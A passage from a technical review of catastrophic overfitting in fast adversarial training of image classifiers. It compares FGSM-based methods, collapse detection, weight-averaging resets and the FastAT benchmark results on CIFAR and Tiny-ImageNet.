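| Momentum (FGSM-MEP) | 43.99% | 43.26% | 49.00% | 49.00% |

The consistency term prevents catastrophic overfitting with an ordinary random start, and all three informed starts prevent it without the term. The term adds more robustness than the informed starts do. It raises the last checkpoint by four to six points for each informed start. With the term in place, replacing random noise with an informed start adds at most 2.2 points, and only 0.03 for FGSM-EP.

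The 2023 comparison supports this. RS-FGSM did not collapse and reached 42.20% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 42.84% for ATTA and 43.26% for FGSM-PGI without its consistency term. Optimizing the starting perturbation during training can raise robust accuracy further. FGSM-SDI, which uses a second network to generate the start for each image, reached 47.91% in the same comparison, but training took 83 minutes instead of 51.

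With both parts, FGSM-MEP slightly outperformed PGD-10 training at 8/255. It reached 49.00% against 48.68% on CIFAR-10, and 25.67% against 25.48% on CIFAR-100, where NuAT reached only 11.32%. Storing a perturbation for every training image would take too much memory on ImageNet, so Jia and colleagues used FGSM-BP there. At 8/255, it reached 14.33% under PGD-50, while RS-FGSM fell to zero.

### FGSM-UAP and shared perturbations

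FGSM-BP works almost as well as the other two versions even though its initial perturbations come from unrelated images. Even a perturbation saved for the same image matches it only loosely, because training crops and flips each image differently in every epoch. FGSM-UAP builds on the idea that a perturbation accumulated across epochs is already shared among many versions of one image and could be shared more widely.

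Their method replaces s with a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that raises the loss on many images. FGSM-CUAP keeps one pattern for each class, and FGSM-FUAP keeps one for each group of images with similar features. Sharing patterns also avoids storing a perturbation for every image.

In Pan and Yao's benchmark, AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 49.44% for FGSM-UAP, 49.55% for FGSM-CUAP, 49.73% for FGSM-FUAP and 49.89% for FGSM-PGI. The starting perturbation evidently doesn't have to be tailored to each image. However, the benchmark tests complete training recipes, so these figures don't show how much the shared start contributes compared with uniform noise.

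### LIET and label information

LIET addresses label leaking, described in the first section. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2023) tests for it by giving each image a random label and computing the FGSM perturbation for that label. If the network then predicts the random label, it is relying on the perturbation instead of the image. The paper argues that the label information in the perturbation eventually dominates the network's predictions and could be a primary cause of catastrophic overfitting.

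Pan and colleagues (2025) built LIET on this explanation in *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination*. They found that after a collapse, adding the perturbation from some images to a different image makes the network more likely to predict the original image's label. LIET uses selected images to capture this transferable label signal and removes it from the attack's starting point, so that the network can't rely on it. It also softens the training labels by different amounts for different classes, which makes the label harder to encode in a perturbation.

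Informed starts may also help because a start that already contains a misleading or neutral pattern makes the label harder to read from the final perturbation. The benchmark results are consistent with this idea but provide little support for it. LIET reached 49.99% under AutoAttack, half a point above FGSM-UAP and 0.1 points above FGSM-PGI. FGSM-CUAP chooses its start according to the correct class, which might reveal the label, yet it did no worse than FGSM-UAP.

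### Larger budgets

GAT, NuAT and FGSM-PGI do very well at the standard budget but do not prevent collapse at larger ones. Lin and colleagues compared them on CIFAR-10 under PGD-50-10. They took the GAT and NuAT results from de Jorge and colleagues and ran FGSM-PGI themselves, with settings tuned for each budget.

| Method | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 50.98% | 14.93% | 1.25% |
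| NuAT | 50.10% | 17.54% | 3.29% |
| FGSM-PGI | 52.86% | 5.19% | 4.16% |
| RS-FGSM with AAER | 46.14% | 32.17% | 23.87% |
| N-FGSM | 47.91% | 36.23% | 27.14% |
| N-FGSM with AAER | 48.31% | 36.52% | 28.20% |

Two consistency penalties from multi-step training fared no better. TRADES penalizes the divergence between the predicted probabilities for clean and attacked images, and adversarial logit pairing penalizes the squared distance between the logits for the same two images. When Lin and colleagues added a one-step version of either penalty to RS-FGSM, training still collapsed at 12/255 and 16/255.

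These penalties use only the endpoints of the attack, and a larger budget leaves more room for the loss to rise and fall in between. That can't be the whole explanation, because AAER also uses only the endpoints and remains stable. But AAER takes effect specifically when the loss falls along the step, the direct sign of overshooting, and Lin and colleagues tuned its weights for each budget.

### Keeping the loss steady between epochs

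A network's training loss can also be compared with its own past values. Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Smooth Convergence*, observed that collapses at large budgets come with abrupt changes in the training loss. Their constraint limits the change between neighbouring epochs:

|Lₜ − Lₜ₋₁| ≤ γ

Here Lₜ is the training loss in epoch t, and γ is the largest change allowed. If γ is too small, the network learns too slowly, and if it is too large, the constraint has no effect. The training loss usually drops during catastrophic overfitting, and the constraint limits that drop. The method works with any attack and any initial perturbation.

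FGSM-RS-CS applies the constraint to RS-FGSM. In Pan and Yao's benchmark on CIFAR-10, it raised average AutoAttack accuracy from 43.09% to 48.64% and reduced the standard deviation over three runs from 5.33 points to 0.38. Part of the gain comes from avoiding failed runs. If one of the three RS-FGSM runs failed and the other two did equally well, those two would have reached about 46% to 47%, roughly two points below the FGSM-RS-CS average.

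The constraint was less useful with an informed start. Combined with the momentum start from FGSM-PGI, it gave 45.35%, well below the 49.89% of FGSM-PGI itself. It could also miss a collapse that hardly changes the training loss, and Pan's measurements suggest that such a collapse is possible.

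## Detecting collapse, stopping and restoring the weights

Noise schemes and penalties that work on one dataset can fail on another, so a network's robustness is worth checking during training. A short multi-step attack usually reveals a collapse. If the network suddenly fails this check, the trainer can stop training and keep an earlier copy, return the weights to a safer state and continue training, or try to repair the collapsed network.

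### Early stopping

Wong and colleagues proposed the simplest such check along with RS-FGSM. At the end of each epoch, they attack a single batch of 128 training images with five-step PGD from one starting point. If accuracy on the batch drops suddenly, they stop training and use the network from before the drop. Training images suffice because a collapsed network misclassifies them too when they are attacked with PGD. An epoch on CIFAR-10 has 391 batches of this size, each requiring two gradient computations, so the check adds less than 1% to the computation.

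With so few images, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about four points, so the check would miss a slow decline but would clearly show a fall from 45% to nearly zero.

Wong and colleagues used early stopping to keep two kinds of training from ending with zero robust accuracy. For comparison, the last row gives their best setting, which does not need early stopping.

| Training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Stopped early | Clean accuracy | PGD-50-10 accuracy | Minutes |
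|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise, step 8/255 | no | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| No noise, step 8/255 | yes | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
| Random start, step 16/255 | no | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Random start, step 16/255 | yes | 70.93% | 40.38% | 8.8 |
| Random start, step 10/255 | no | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |

Early stopping recovers most of the robustness, but the resulting networks are still six to seven points less robust than the stable one, and their clean accuracy is about 13 points lower. The learning-rate schedule probably explains much of these gaps. The learning rate rises during the first half of the 30 epochs and then falls to zero. Judging by the training times, the early-stopped runs ended after about 19 and 22 epochs, when the learning rate was still more than half its maximum. They missed the final epochs, when the learning rate is low and networks usually gain a good deal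 of accuracy.

Early stopping keeps a partly trained network but does not remove the cause of the failure. It helps less at large perturbation budgets, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed with RS-FGSM at 16/255.

The check can also miss collapse if the attack has too few steps. Pan's collapsed network still had 86% accuracy under a three-step attack. Five steps were enough for Wong and colleagues, but ten are safer and still take little compute on a single batch.

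### Signals that come before the drop

By the time accuracy under PGD has fallen, the network is already damaged. An earlier signal would let the trainer change the attack or the weights while the network is still robust.

*Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) compares the network's output scores on FGSM and PGD-7 versions of the same image. The distance between the scores stayed steady during PGD-7 training but jumped when single-step training collapsed, around epoch 30 in one case and epoch 180 in another. The jump coincided with the rise in PGD loss, so it gave no advance warning. Computing the distance also requires a seven-step attack, which could be used to measure robust accuracy directly.

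PertAlign, the signal that Teymourian and colleagues propose, needs no extra attack. It is the cosine between the input gradients before and after the attack step:

PertAlign = cos(∇ₓ L(θ, x + η, y), ∇ₓ L(θ, x + η + δ, y))

Here η is the random start and δ is the step. Training already provides both gradients with almost no extra computation, as described for SORA. A value near 1 means a second attack step would continue in much the same direction as the first, while a value near 0 means it would be nearly perpendicular. In the latter case, a single step no longer approximates PGD well.

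In the FGSM run where ELLE's measure lagged, PertAlign began to drop near batch 3,775, before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated near batch 3,825. GradAlign's cosine fell at the same time as PertAlign, but computing it requires an extra gradient. ELLE's measure also has no fixed range, which makes a sudden change harder to judge. The share of abnormal examples and the divergence between clean and attacked predictions changed only after the two accuracies had separated.

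PertAlign's lead of 50 batches is about an eighth of an epoch, so it is useful only if the training program checks it continuously and can act at once. Teymourian and colleagues suggest using it to improve a 2020 method by Li, Wang, Jana and Carin, which trains with single-step attacks and switches to PGD when accuracy under PGD drops. Most of that method's extra time goes into measuring PGD accuracy, and PertAlign could replace those measurements.

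An automatic trigger would still need a threshold, and one value may not suit every dataset, since PertAlign was lower on average on PathMNIST than on CIFAR-10 even during stable training. The cosine also ignores changes in the gradient's length. In the one-pixel example from the first section, it is exactly 1 for any step that stops short of the loss peak and −1 for any step past it, so it never declines gradually. But real images have thousands of pixel values, and the curvature that precedes a collapse evidently turns the gradient as well as shortening it.

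### The collapse, batch by batch

Pan recorded the collapse in more detail by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and saving the weights every 100 batches. Training collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 on all three random seeds. The table compares the last checkpoint before the collapse with the next one.

| Measurement | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
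| PGD-10 accuracy | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the training attack and a PGD-10 attack | 0.82 | 0.00 |

In a repeat run with checkpoints every 25 batches, the sharp drop lasted about 75 batches.

The cosine in the last row also gave some warning. At a resolution of 50 batches, it declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before PGD-10 accuracy fell. This lead is longer than PertAlign's 50 batches, but computing the cosine takes a PGD attack. The two experiments also used different training schedules, so they don't show which signal comes earlier.

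Measurements taken once per epoch gave no reliable warning. Pan looked for growing fluctuations in the published training curves of 11 collapsed runs and found them in only three. The gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy was also unreliable, since runs that did not collapse sometimes had gaps of 15 points.

The drop was also uneven across images. Of the validation images that the network initially classified correctly under attack, 16% became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image. In these images, the correct class tended to have only a small lead over the next one. Images became vulnerable in a similar order in a second, independently trained network (a rank correlation of 0.48). However, tracking the small-lead images separately did not give an earlier alarm.

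### Why the averaged weights stay robust

Alongside the weights w, Pan saved their running exponential average w̄, which changes after every update according to

w̄ ← 0.9995 w̄ + 0.0005 w

While the trained weights lost their robustness, a network using the averaged weights kept a PGD-10 accuracy of 44% to 46%. The network's batch-normalization layers rescale signals using stored statistics, which don't fit the averaged weights. Until these statistics were recalculated on 4,096 training images, the averaged network performed no better than chance.

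Pan then examined the path between the two sets of weights by testing networks at intermediate points:

w(α) = w̄ + α(w − w̄)

At α = 0 this is the averaged network, and at α = 1 it is the trained one. For six pairs of checkpoints saved after the collapse, moving from 0 to 1 removed 69% to 77% of the PGD-10 accuracy, with most of the drop beyond α = 0.6. The training loss, with the attack recomputed at every point, stayed within 7.5% of its usual level and was no lower at α = 1. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss, so training neither prevents the drift nor reverses it.

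A 7.5% change in the loss may be larger than it sounds. Training used label smoothing of 0.4, which spreads part of each label's probability over all ten classes. The smoothed loss can't fall below about 1.44, and assigning equal probability to every class gives a loss of 2.30. If the measured loss included this smoothing and stood at 1.8, a 7.5% change would cover about 16% of the range between guessing and a perfect fit. Even so, the loss changes far less than robustness does along this path.

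The averaged weights survive the drop partly because they change slowly. Weights from the most recent 75 updates make up only 3.7% of the average, and those from the most recent 600 make up 26%. This delay can protect the average only temporarily.

Pan also argues that the drift is random and therefore cancels out in the average. The mathematical version of this argument confuses two cases. If the weights fluctuate around a fixed point, averaging removes most of the fluctuation, but then the weights don't keep drifting. If they follow a random walk, the average drifts too, and its mean squared displacement is about a third of that of the final weights when all steps count equally.

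Training curves from Pan and Yao's benchmark show that in four of 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs, the averaged weights also collapsed, 6 to 24 epochs after the trained ones. In the other seven, they survived to the end of training. On CIFAR-100, the averaged weights collapsed in all nine runs that Pan could check, sometimes only one epoch after the trained ones. Averaging therefore gives the trainer time to react, but how much time varies greatly.

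### Resetting the weights to their average

Pan's remedy is to copy the averaged weights back into the network when robustness drops, then continue training. This works only if the average stays robust long enough, so the method also changes the training loss:

L = CE(z_c, y) + (γ/B) ‖Z_c − Z_a‖* + m‖z_c − z_a‖²

CE is the cross-entropy loss with label smoothing. The vectors z_c and z_a are the network's scores for the clean and attacked image, Z_c and Z_a contain these scores for a batch of B images, and γ and m are weights that grow during training. The last term keeps each image's scores similar under attack, and the nuclear norm does the same for the batch as a whole, as in NuAT. With the last term alone, training was stable but the network was less robust. Using both terms gave the strongest single-step setup that Pan tested, but training collapsed in two of four runs.

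The reset rule uses PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 validation images, which the benchmark's procedure already measures after every epoch:

1. Record the best PGD-10 accuracy the trained weights have reached so far.
2. Subtract the current accuracy from it.
3. If the difference exceeds 8 points, replace the trained weights with the averaged ones.
4. Wait at least three epochs before another reset, and allow no more than five in total.

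For example, if the best accuracy so far is 54%, a drop to 45% triggers a reset but a drop to 47% does not. Without the waiting period, the rule could trigger another reset immediately, because the averaged network usually starts below the previous best accuracy.

The 8-point threshold comes from the observed drops. Over 600 epochs of healthy training, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while the first bad epoch of every collapse brought a drop of at least 9.6 points. Pan also tried other thresholds on CIFAR-10:

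| Threshold | AutoAttack accuracy of each run |
|---|---|
| 3 points | 50.42%, 49.90%, 50.54% |
| 5 points | 50.72%, 50.43%, 50.57%, 50.63% |
| 8 points | 50.19%, 50.40%, 50.61%, 50.60% |
| 10 points | 7.94% |
| 12 points | 50.40%, 7.84% |

The run with a 10-point threshold repeated the third 8-point run and was identical to it through epoch 18. At 8 points, the rule fired at the first bad epoch and the run recovered to 50.61%. At 10 points, it fired one epoch later, when the collapse had already affected the average too much, and the run ended at 7.94%. A threshold that is too low does much less harm. At 3 points, the rule fired unnecessarily two to five times per run, but accuracy hardly fell. The 8-point threshold is only 1.6 points below the smallest recorded collapse, about one standard error for 1,000 images, so 5 points looks safer.

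Two further experiments suggest that the reset itself rescues the run. When Pan ignored the accuracy signal and reset the weights at epoch 18, the same seed reached 49.99%. The run ended at 7.05% when the signal triggered a change in the loss instead of a reset.

A gentler version, which pulled the weights a little toward their average at regular intervals, was less reliable. Four of five runs ended above 50%, but the fifth collapsed to 7.14%. The pull was activated by a difference between predictions, and in that run the difference stayed too small. Making the pull two and a half times stronger made training fail completely.

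### How much the reset contributes

The four runs with the 8-point threshold averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 49.99% for LIET and 50.49% for the multi-step reference with averaged weights. Without the reset rule, two runs collapsed and ended at about 7.5%, while the other two averaged 50.67%.

But the rule rescued only one of these four runs (Pan counts three resets in the text and four in a table). It never fired in the other three, which stayed robust without it. One of those three had the same seed as an unguarded run that collapsed. The same seed can lead to different outcomes because small changes to the program alter the sequence of random numbers, and therefore which runs fail. Pan acknowledges that four successes are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%.

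The method reached 27.15% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 20.47% on Tiny-ImageNet, better than the multi-step reference on both. The reset was never triggered in these runs, so the results are evidence for the loss but not for the reset. The loss terms also had to be reweighted for each dataset. With the CIFAR-10 value of γ, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only 11.20%.

Resetting the weights does not fix plain FGSM training. With resets, it ended at 38.34%, about the same as the 37.28% it reaches in the benchmark with averaged weights and no resets. With unlimited resets, the rule was triggered 68 times in 100 epochs. Pan's explanation is that FGSM training pushes the weights steadily in one direction, so the average follows them. A reset also leaves the attack and the loss unchanged, so the same problem soon recurs.

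### Collapses that the validation check misses

One of Pan's unguarded runs collapsed without any sign in the validation results. PGD-10 accuracy on the validation images was still 59.2% at the end of training, and the cosine between the training attack and PGD was high, at 0.854. But on the test images, accuracy was 25.6% under PGD-50 and 7.57% under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy was 92.58%, about 12 points higher than that of the robust networks.

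Pan believes that the network had memorized the validation distribution. But the comparison changes the attack as well as the images, and a network with strong gradient masking could withstand ten attack steps and fail against fifty on any set of images. Running PGD-50 on the validation images would help separate the two explanations. Either way, the unusually high clean accuracy was reason for suspicion.

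Another collapsed network had a validation accuracy of 43.2% under PGD-10, which looks normal, but its AutoAttack accuracy was 7.5%. Its cosine had fallen to 0.055, so checking it would have revealed the collapse. Pan suggests multiplying validation accuracy by the cosine when choosing which checkpoint to keep, which would reject this network but not the first.

### Repairing a collapsed network

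If no robust copy of the weights is available, brief retraining can sometimes make the collapsed network usable again. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, borrowed this idea from work on backdoors. A backdoored network gives a particular answer whenever an image contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. They argue that the label information in FGSM perturbations, which LIET tries to remove, acts as such a trigger in a collapsed network. As evidence, they showed that penalizing the part of the attack direction shared by images of the same class prevented the collapse.

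After a collapse, they interrupt adversarial training and train the network on clean images for one epoch. They tried retraining every layer, retraining only the first few, and resetting the first few to random values before retraining. The table shows the final networks for CIFAR-10 at 16/255, where both RS-FGSM and FGSM-MEP had collapsed in all three runs.

| Repair | RS-FGSM, AutoAttack | Stable runs | FGSM-MEP, AutoAttack | Stable runs |
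|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00% | 0 of 3 | 0.00% | 0 of 3 |
| Retrain all layers | 15.11% | 3 of 3 | 20.15% | 3 of 3 |
| Retrain only the first layers | 0.00% | 0 of 3 | 20.75% | 1 of 3 |
| Reinitialize and freeze the first layers, retrain the rest | 15.22% | 3 of 3 | 20.78% | 1 of 3 |
| Reinitialize the first layers, retrain all | 15.28% | 3 of 3 | 21.04% | 3 of 3 |
| The same, with a limit on weight changes | 14.93% | 3 of 3 | 18.50% | 3 of 3 |

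Retraining the whole network worked in every run, with or without reinitialized layers. Repair also did better than early stopping. The best RS-FGSM checkpoint from before the collapse had 12.63% accuracy under AutoAttack and 54.69% on clean images, while the network repaired by retraining all layers reached 15.11% and 73.79%. The extra training epochs probably account for part of this gain.

Zhao and colleagues warn that the benefit is often temporary and the collapse tends to return. An epoch on clean images removes the network's reliance on the perturbation, but training then resumes with the same single-step attack that caused that reliance. Even the stable RS-FGSM repairs remain below the 19.00% that N-FGSM reached at this budget on a similar network.

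### Limiting outlying weights

For a more lasting remedy, Zhao and colleagues looked at the weights themselves. Collapsed networks contained some weights far larger than the average in their layer, which stable networks did not. This resembles Andriushchenko and Flammarion's small network, where the weights of one filter grew much more than the others. The new penalty targets these outliers. For a weight w in a convolutional layer whose weights have an average absolute value of M, it is

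exp(|w − M| / M − 10) · |w − M|

A tiny constant in the denominator, omitted here, prevents division by zero. If M is 0.01, a weight of 0.02 adds about 0.000001 to the loss, a weight of 0.11 adds 0.1, and a weight of 0.15 adds 7.6. The penalty therefore lets ordinary weights change almost freely but strongly discourages extreme ones.

With this penalty, neither method collapsed in three runs at 16/255. RS-FGSM reached 15.70% accuracy under AutoAttack and FGSM-MEP reached 22.21%, both slightly better than any of the repaired networks. FGSM-MEP also kept more clean accuracy with the penalty (65.33%) than after retraining all layers (58.25%).

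Simpler ways of limiting the weights did not work as well. With an ordinary penalty on squared weights, the model still lost robustness late in training. Clipping outliers at the same threshold partly helped, but training remained unstable and could collapse again at any time.

It is less clear that the outliers cause the collapse. Pan found that the weight changes during a collapse were spread widely across the network.

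Restoring only the layers that had changed most raised PGD-10 accuracy from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% for the healthy network. This suggests that replacing a few layers of a collapsed network without retraining it will not restore its robustness. The experiment used plain FGSM at 8/255 and involved no retraining, so it doesn't contradict the success of the penalty, which acts from the start of training.

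## Testing whether the robustness is real

A remedy for catastrophic overfitting works only if the trained network withstands attacks stronger than those used to train it and choose its checkpoint. Published comparisons often use a weaker test, and a stronger attack can move a method from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

### A test procedure

Six checks cover the main ways in which a fragile network can look robust.

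| Check | False impression it removes |
|---|---|
| PGD with at least 50 steps and ten random restarts | The attack failed only because it was too short or started from an unlucky point |
| AutoAttack | Misleading gradients defeat every PGD run, so the network looks robust |
| Several random seeds, with each result listed | One lucky run passes for a stable method |
| The final checkpoint as well as the best one | A saved early copy hides a later collapse |
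| Training at larger budgets | A method that barely avoids collapse at 8/255 looks safe |
| A second dataset and a second network | Settings that suit one CIFAR-10 network pass for a general remedy |

PGD has enough steps when adding more no longer lowers accuracy. In Pan and Yao's benchmark on CIFAR-100, going from 10 steps to 50 lowered N-FGSM's accuracy only from 30.58% to 30.35%. NuAT's accuracy fell from 25.37% to 21.63%, and AutoAttack lowered it further, to 14.41%.

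Varying the size of the test attack is another check that takes little compute. A larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so accuracy under a good attack can't rise as the budget grows. Epsilon overfitting shows up as a rise in accuracy. A collapsed network that Teymourian and colleagues trained with plain FGSM at 8/255 had 38.17% accuracy under FGSM at 3/255 but 91.33% at 5/255, so the problem is visible without running PGD. An N-FGSM network's accuracy fell from 69.31% to 62.83% over the same range and kept falling at larger budgets.

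Three seeds, the usual number, are too few to establish that a method is stable, though they can reveal that it isn't. Even if all three runs succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level. If a method fails in 20% of runs on average, it takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

Averages can also hide failed runs. In one of Teymourian and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, N-FGSM with the AAER penalty has an average clean accuracy of 33.03% and a standard deviation of 32.56 points. Two networks at 10%, the level of guessing, and one at 79% would give these figures. The same row lists an average accuracy of 43.96% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy for the same networks, so the AutoAttack average probably leaves out the failed runs.

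The final checkpoint shows whether training stayed stable, while the best one indicates how robust a network the method can produce when someone monitors training. Using the best checkpoint also avoids penalizing a method for ordinary robust overfitting late in a long run.

Training with a larger perturbation budget can separate methods that perform similarly at a smaller one. At 12/255 on CIFAR-10, Teymourian and colleagues measured PGD-10 accuracies of 36.65% for MultiGrad and 37.54% for N-FGSM. At 16/255, MultiGrad fell to 0.00% and N-FGSM to 29.23%. ATAS, which had worked at 8/255, had already fallen to 12.08% at 12/255, with a standard deviation of almost 10 points.

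### The FastAT Benchmark

Training set-up can matter more than the choice of method. When Teymourian and colleagues reduced the batch size from 128 images to 32, N-FGSM's PGD-10 accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 48.73% to 46.02%. At both batch sizes, N-FGSM and SORA were less than half a percentage point apart.

Pan and Yao built the FastAT Benchmark to remove such differences. They reimplemented more than twenty methods in one codebase and used one network per dataset, ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and PreActResNet-18 for Tiny-ImageNet. Every run lasted 100 epochs with the same learning-rate schedule, image augmentation and label smoothing, and no method could use additional or synthetic images. They held out 1,000 training images for validation, or 2,000 on Tiny-ImageNet, and chose the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on these images as the final model. They averaged the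 results over three seeds.

The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for most of the methods, with standard deviations for AutoAttack. SSAT is the benchmark's name for Kim, Lee and Lee's search along the FGSM direction.

| Method | Clean | PGD-50 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| NuAT | 80.98% | 54.63% | 50.10 ± 0.18% |
| LIET | 80.68% | 55.97% | 49.99 ± 0.15% |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.72% | 55.82% | 49.89 ± 0.08% |
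| FGSM-UAP | 80.61% | 55.77% | 49.44 ± 0.14% |
| GAT | 85.10% | 53.81% | 49.15 ± 0.15% |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.54% | 53.12% | 48.64 ± 0.38% |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 52.87% | 47.99 ± 0.62% |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 53.07% | 47.77 ± 0.41% |
| N-FGSM with AAER | 77.67% | 52.37% | 47.38 ± 0.18% |
| ZeroGrad | 75.85% | 51.06% | 45.94 ± 2.19% |
| RS-FGSM | 77.66% | 48.27% | 43.09 ± 5.33% |
| SSAT | 84.80% | 51.46% | 38.33 ± 1.55% |
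| FGSM | 69.17% | 42.49% | 37.28 ± 0.30% |
| ELLE | 77.78% | 47.19% | 32.46 ± 25.27% |
| Multi-step | 85.35% | 46.31% | 44.33 ± 0.08% |
| Multi-step, averaged weights | 82.36% | 54.17% | 50.49 ± 0.15% |

The top three single-step methods are effectively tied, since the differences between them are no larger than the variation between runs. Multi-step training with averaged weights leads them by 0.4 to 0.6 points, a small but probably real gap.

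### Where PGD and AutoAttack disagree

For most of the single-step methods, AutoAttack accuracy is 4.5 to 6.5 points lower than PGD-50 accuracy. The gap is 13 points for SSAT and almost 15 for ELLE, but for different reasons.

SSAT's AutoAttack accuracy varies little between seeds, so its gap, a likely sign of gradient masking, must be present in every run. ELLE's standard deviation of 25.27 points suggests that one run failed, since two networks at about 47% and one at about 3% would produce ELLE's average and standard deviation. By the same calculation, the failed network would have scored about 47% under PGD-10 and 37% under PGD-50, so PGD-10 would barely have distinguished it from a healthy network.

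Pan and Yao also test with CR Attack, a newer method that Pan helped to develop. On CIFAR-10, its results are within 0.2 points of AutoAttack's for every method except ELLE, whose average accuracy is 39.77% under CR Attack and 32.46% under AutoAttack. Evidently, an attack can match AutoAttack on networks that trained successfully and still overestimate robustness when training has failed.

The choice of attack also determines whether single-step or multi-step training comes out ahead. Six single-step methods beat multi-step training with averaged weights by about 0.5 to 1.8 points under PGD-50, but none does under AutoAttack. A paper that tested only with PGD could therefore have reported that single-step training is more robust than multi-step training.

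### What the benchmark's design hides

Choosing the best checkpoint is a form of early stopping. Andriushchenko and Flammarion, who did not stop early, measured 0.02% robust accuracy for plain FGSM training at 8/255, but the benchmark lists the same method at 37.28% under AutoAttack. The benchmark model's clean accuracy of 69.17% is close to the 71.14% that Wong and colleagues got by stopping an FGSM run before the collapse. The benchmark's tables don't include the final checkpoints, so they don't show which methods stayed stable for all 100 epochs.

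The selection rule can also choose a network that isn't robust, because it favours the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy, and strong gradient masking can inflate that accuracy. This may be why the failed ELLE network was selected, since its PGD-10 accuracy still looked acceptable. Running AutoAttack on a few hundred validation images before accepting a checkpoint would probably have revealed the failure.

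Of the 19 single-step methods, 14 beat plain multi-step training, which scores 44.33%, by at least one percentage point. All 19 score below multi-step training with averaged weights, which reaches 50.49%. Pan and Yao's conclusion that single-step methods can match or surpass multi-step training on CIFAR-10 therefore holds only when the multi-step baseline doesn't use weight averaging.

The plain row, at 44.33%, is also a weak reference. With the same type of network, Teymourian and colleagues measured 46.46% for PGD-10 training and Jia and colleagues measured 48.68%, though their training schedules differed from the benchmark's.

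The two multi-step rows don't fit the description of the benchmark. Pan and Yao write that they applied weight averaging uniformly to every method. If so, the two rows should match, but they differ by more than six points, which the paper doesn't explain. The memory figures suggest that only the plain multi-step row lacks averaging. On CIFAR-10, it uses 1.30 GB, while the averaged multi-step row and the simplest single-step methods all use 1.39 GB. The gap is similar on the other two datasets. Averaging takes extra memory because it keeps a second copy of the weights, so the single-step methods probably used it too. If they did, they should be compared with the averaged row.

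Uniform settings don't affect every method equally either, although Pan and Yao argue that weight averaging and label smoothing give no method an advantage because every method gets them. Averaged weights can stay robust for a while after the trained weights have collapsed, which helps unstable methods most. Label smoothing may add less to LIET, which already softens its training labels, than to methods that normally train on hard labels.

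Pan is the first author of the benchmark and of the papers that introduced LIET and FGSM-UAP, which rank second and fourth among the single-step methods in the table. That doesn't make the results wrong, and the code is public. But the benchmark reimplements rival methods, and the paper doesn't describe how Pan and Yao chose the settings specific to each method. Independent runs would be especially useful for methods such as ELLE, which did much better in its inventors' experiments.

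### More classes and larger images

The benchmark's other two datasets separate methods that look almost equal on CIFAR-10. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% | 26.29% | 19.55% |
| GAT | 49.15% | 22.06% | 11.33% |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% |
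| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% |
| ELLE | 32.46% | 21.21% | 18.81% |
| Multi-step | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% |
| Multi-step, averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |

NuAT has the highest accuracy of all 19 fast methods on CIFAR-10 and the lowest on both of the other datasets. Its clean accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet is only 26.63%, so it misclassifies most images even without an attack. GAT, by contrast, keeps 57.33% clean accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, one of the highest figures in the benchmark, but little of its robustness. LIET and FGSM-PGI stay close to the averaged multi-step reference on all three datasets. LIET exceeds it on Tiny-ImageNet by 0.11 points, which is within the variation between runs.

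NuAT's failure on CIFAR-100 may be largely due to tuning. Teymourian and colleagues used a penalty weight of 4 on ten-class datasets, but found that NuAT training collapsed at that weight on datasets with many classes, so they reduced it to 1 for those. With PreActResNet-18, NuAT then reached 22.13% on CIFAR-100, close to the 22.88% of PGD-10 training. It still failed on Tiny-ImageNet at the lower weight, averaging 10.32%.

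### Changing only the network

A method can also fail when the data stay the same and only the network changes. Teymourian and colleagues trained four networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, keeping each method's settings the same across all four. SENet-18 is a ResNet-18 with an added mechanism that learns how strongly to weight each channel. The table gives average AutoAttack accuracy over three seeds.

| Method | PreActResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | SENet-18 | WideResNet-28-10 |
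|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM | 42.48% | 14.15% | 27.49% | 0.00% |
| ZeroGrad | 43.05% | 42.61% | 14.32% | 0.00% |
| NuAT | 45.90% | 18.60% | 10.53% | 7.13% |
| ELLE | 40.63% | 40.33% | 40.86% | 16.89% |
| GradAlign | 42.49% | 42.49% | 42.41% | 43.63% |
| N-FGSM | 43.95% | 43.96% | 43.93% | 45.26% |
| SORA | 43.83% | 43.97% | 43.82% | 44.96% |
| PGD-10 training | 46.15% | 46.46% | 46.42% | 47.17% |

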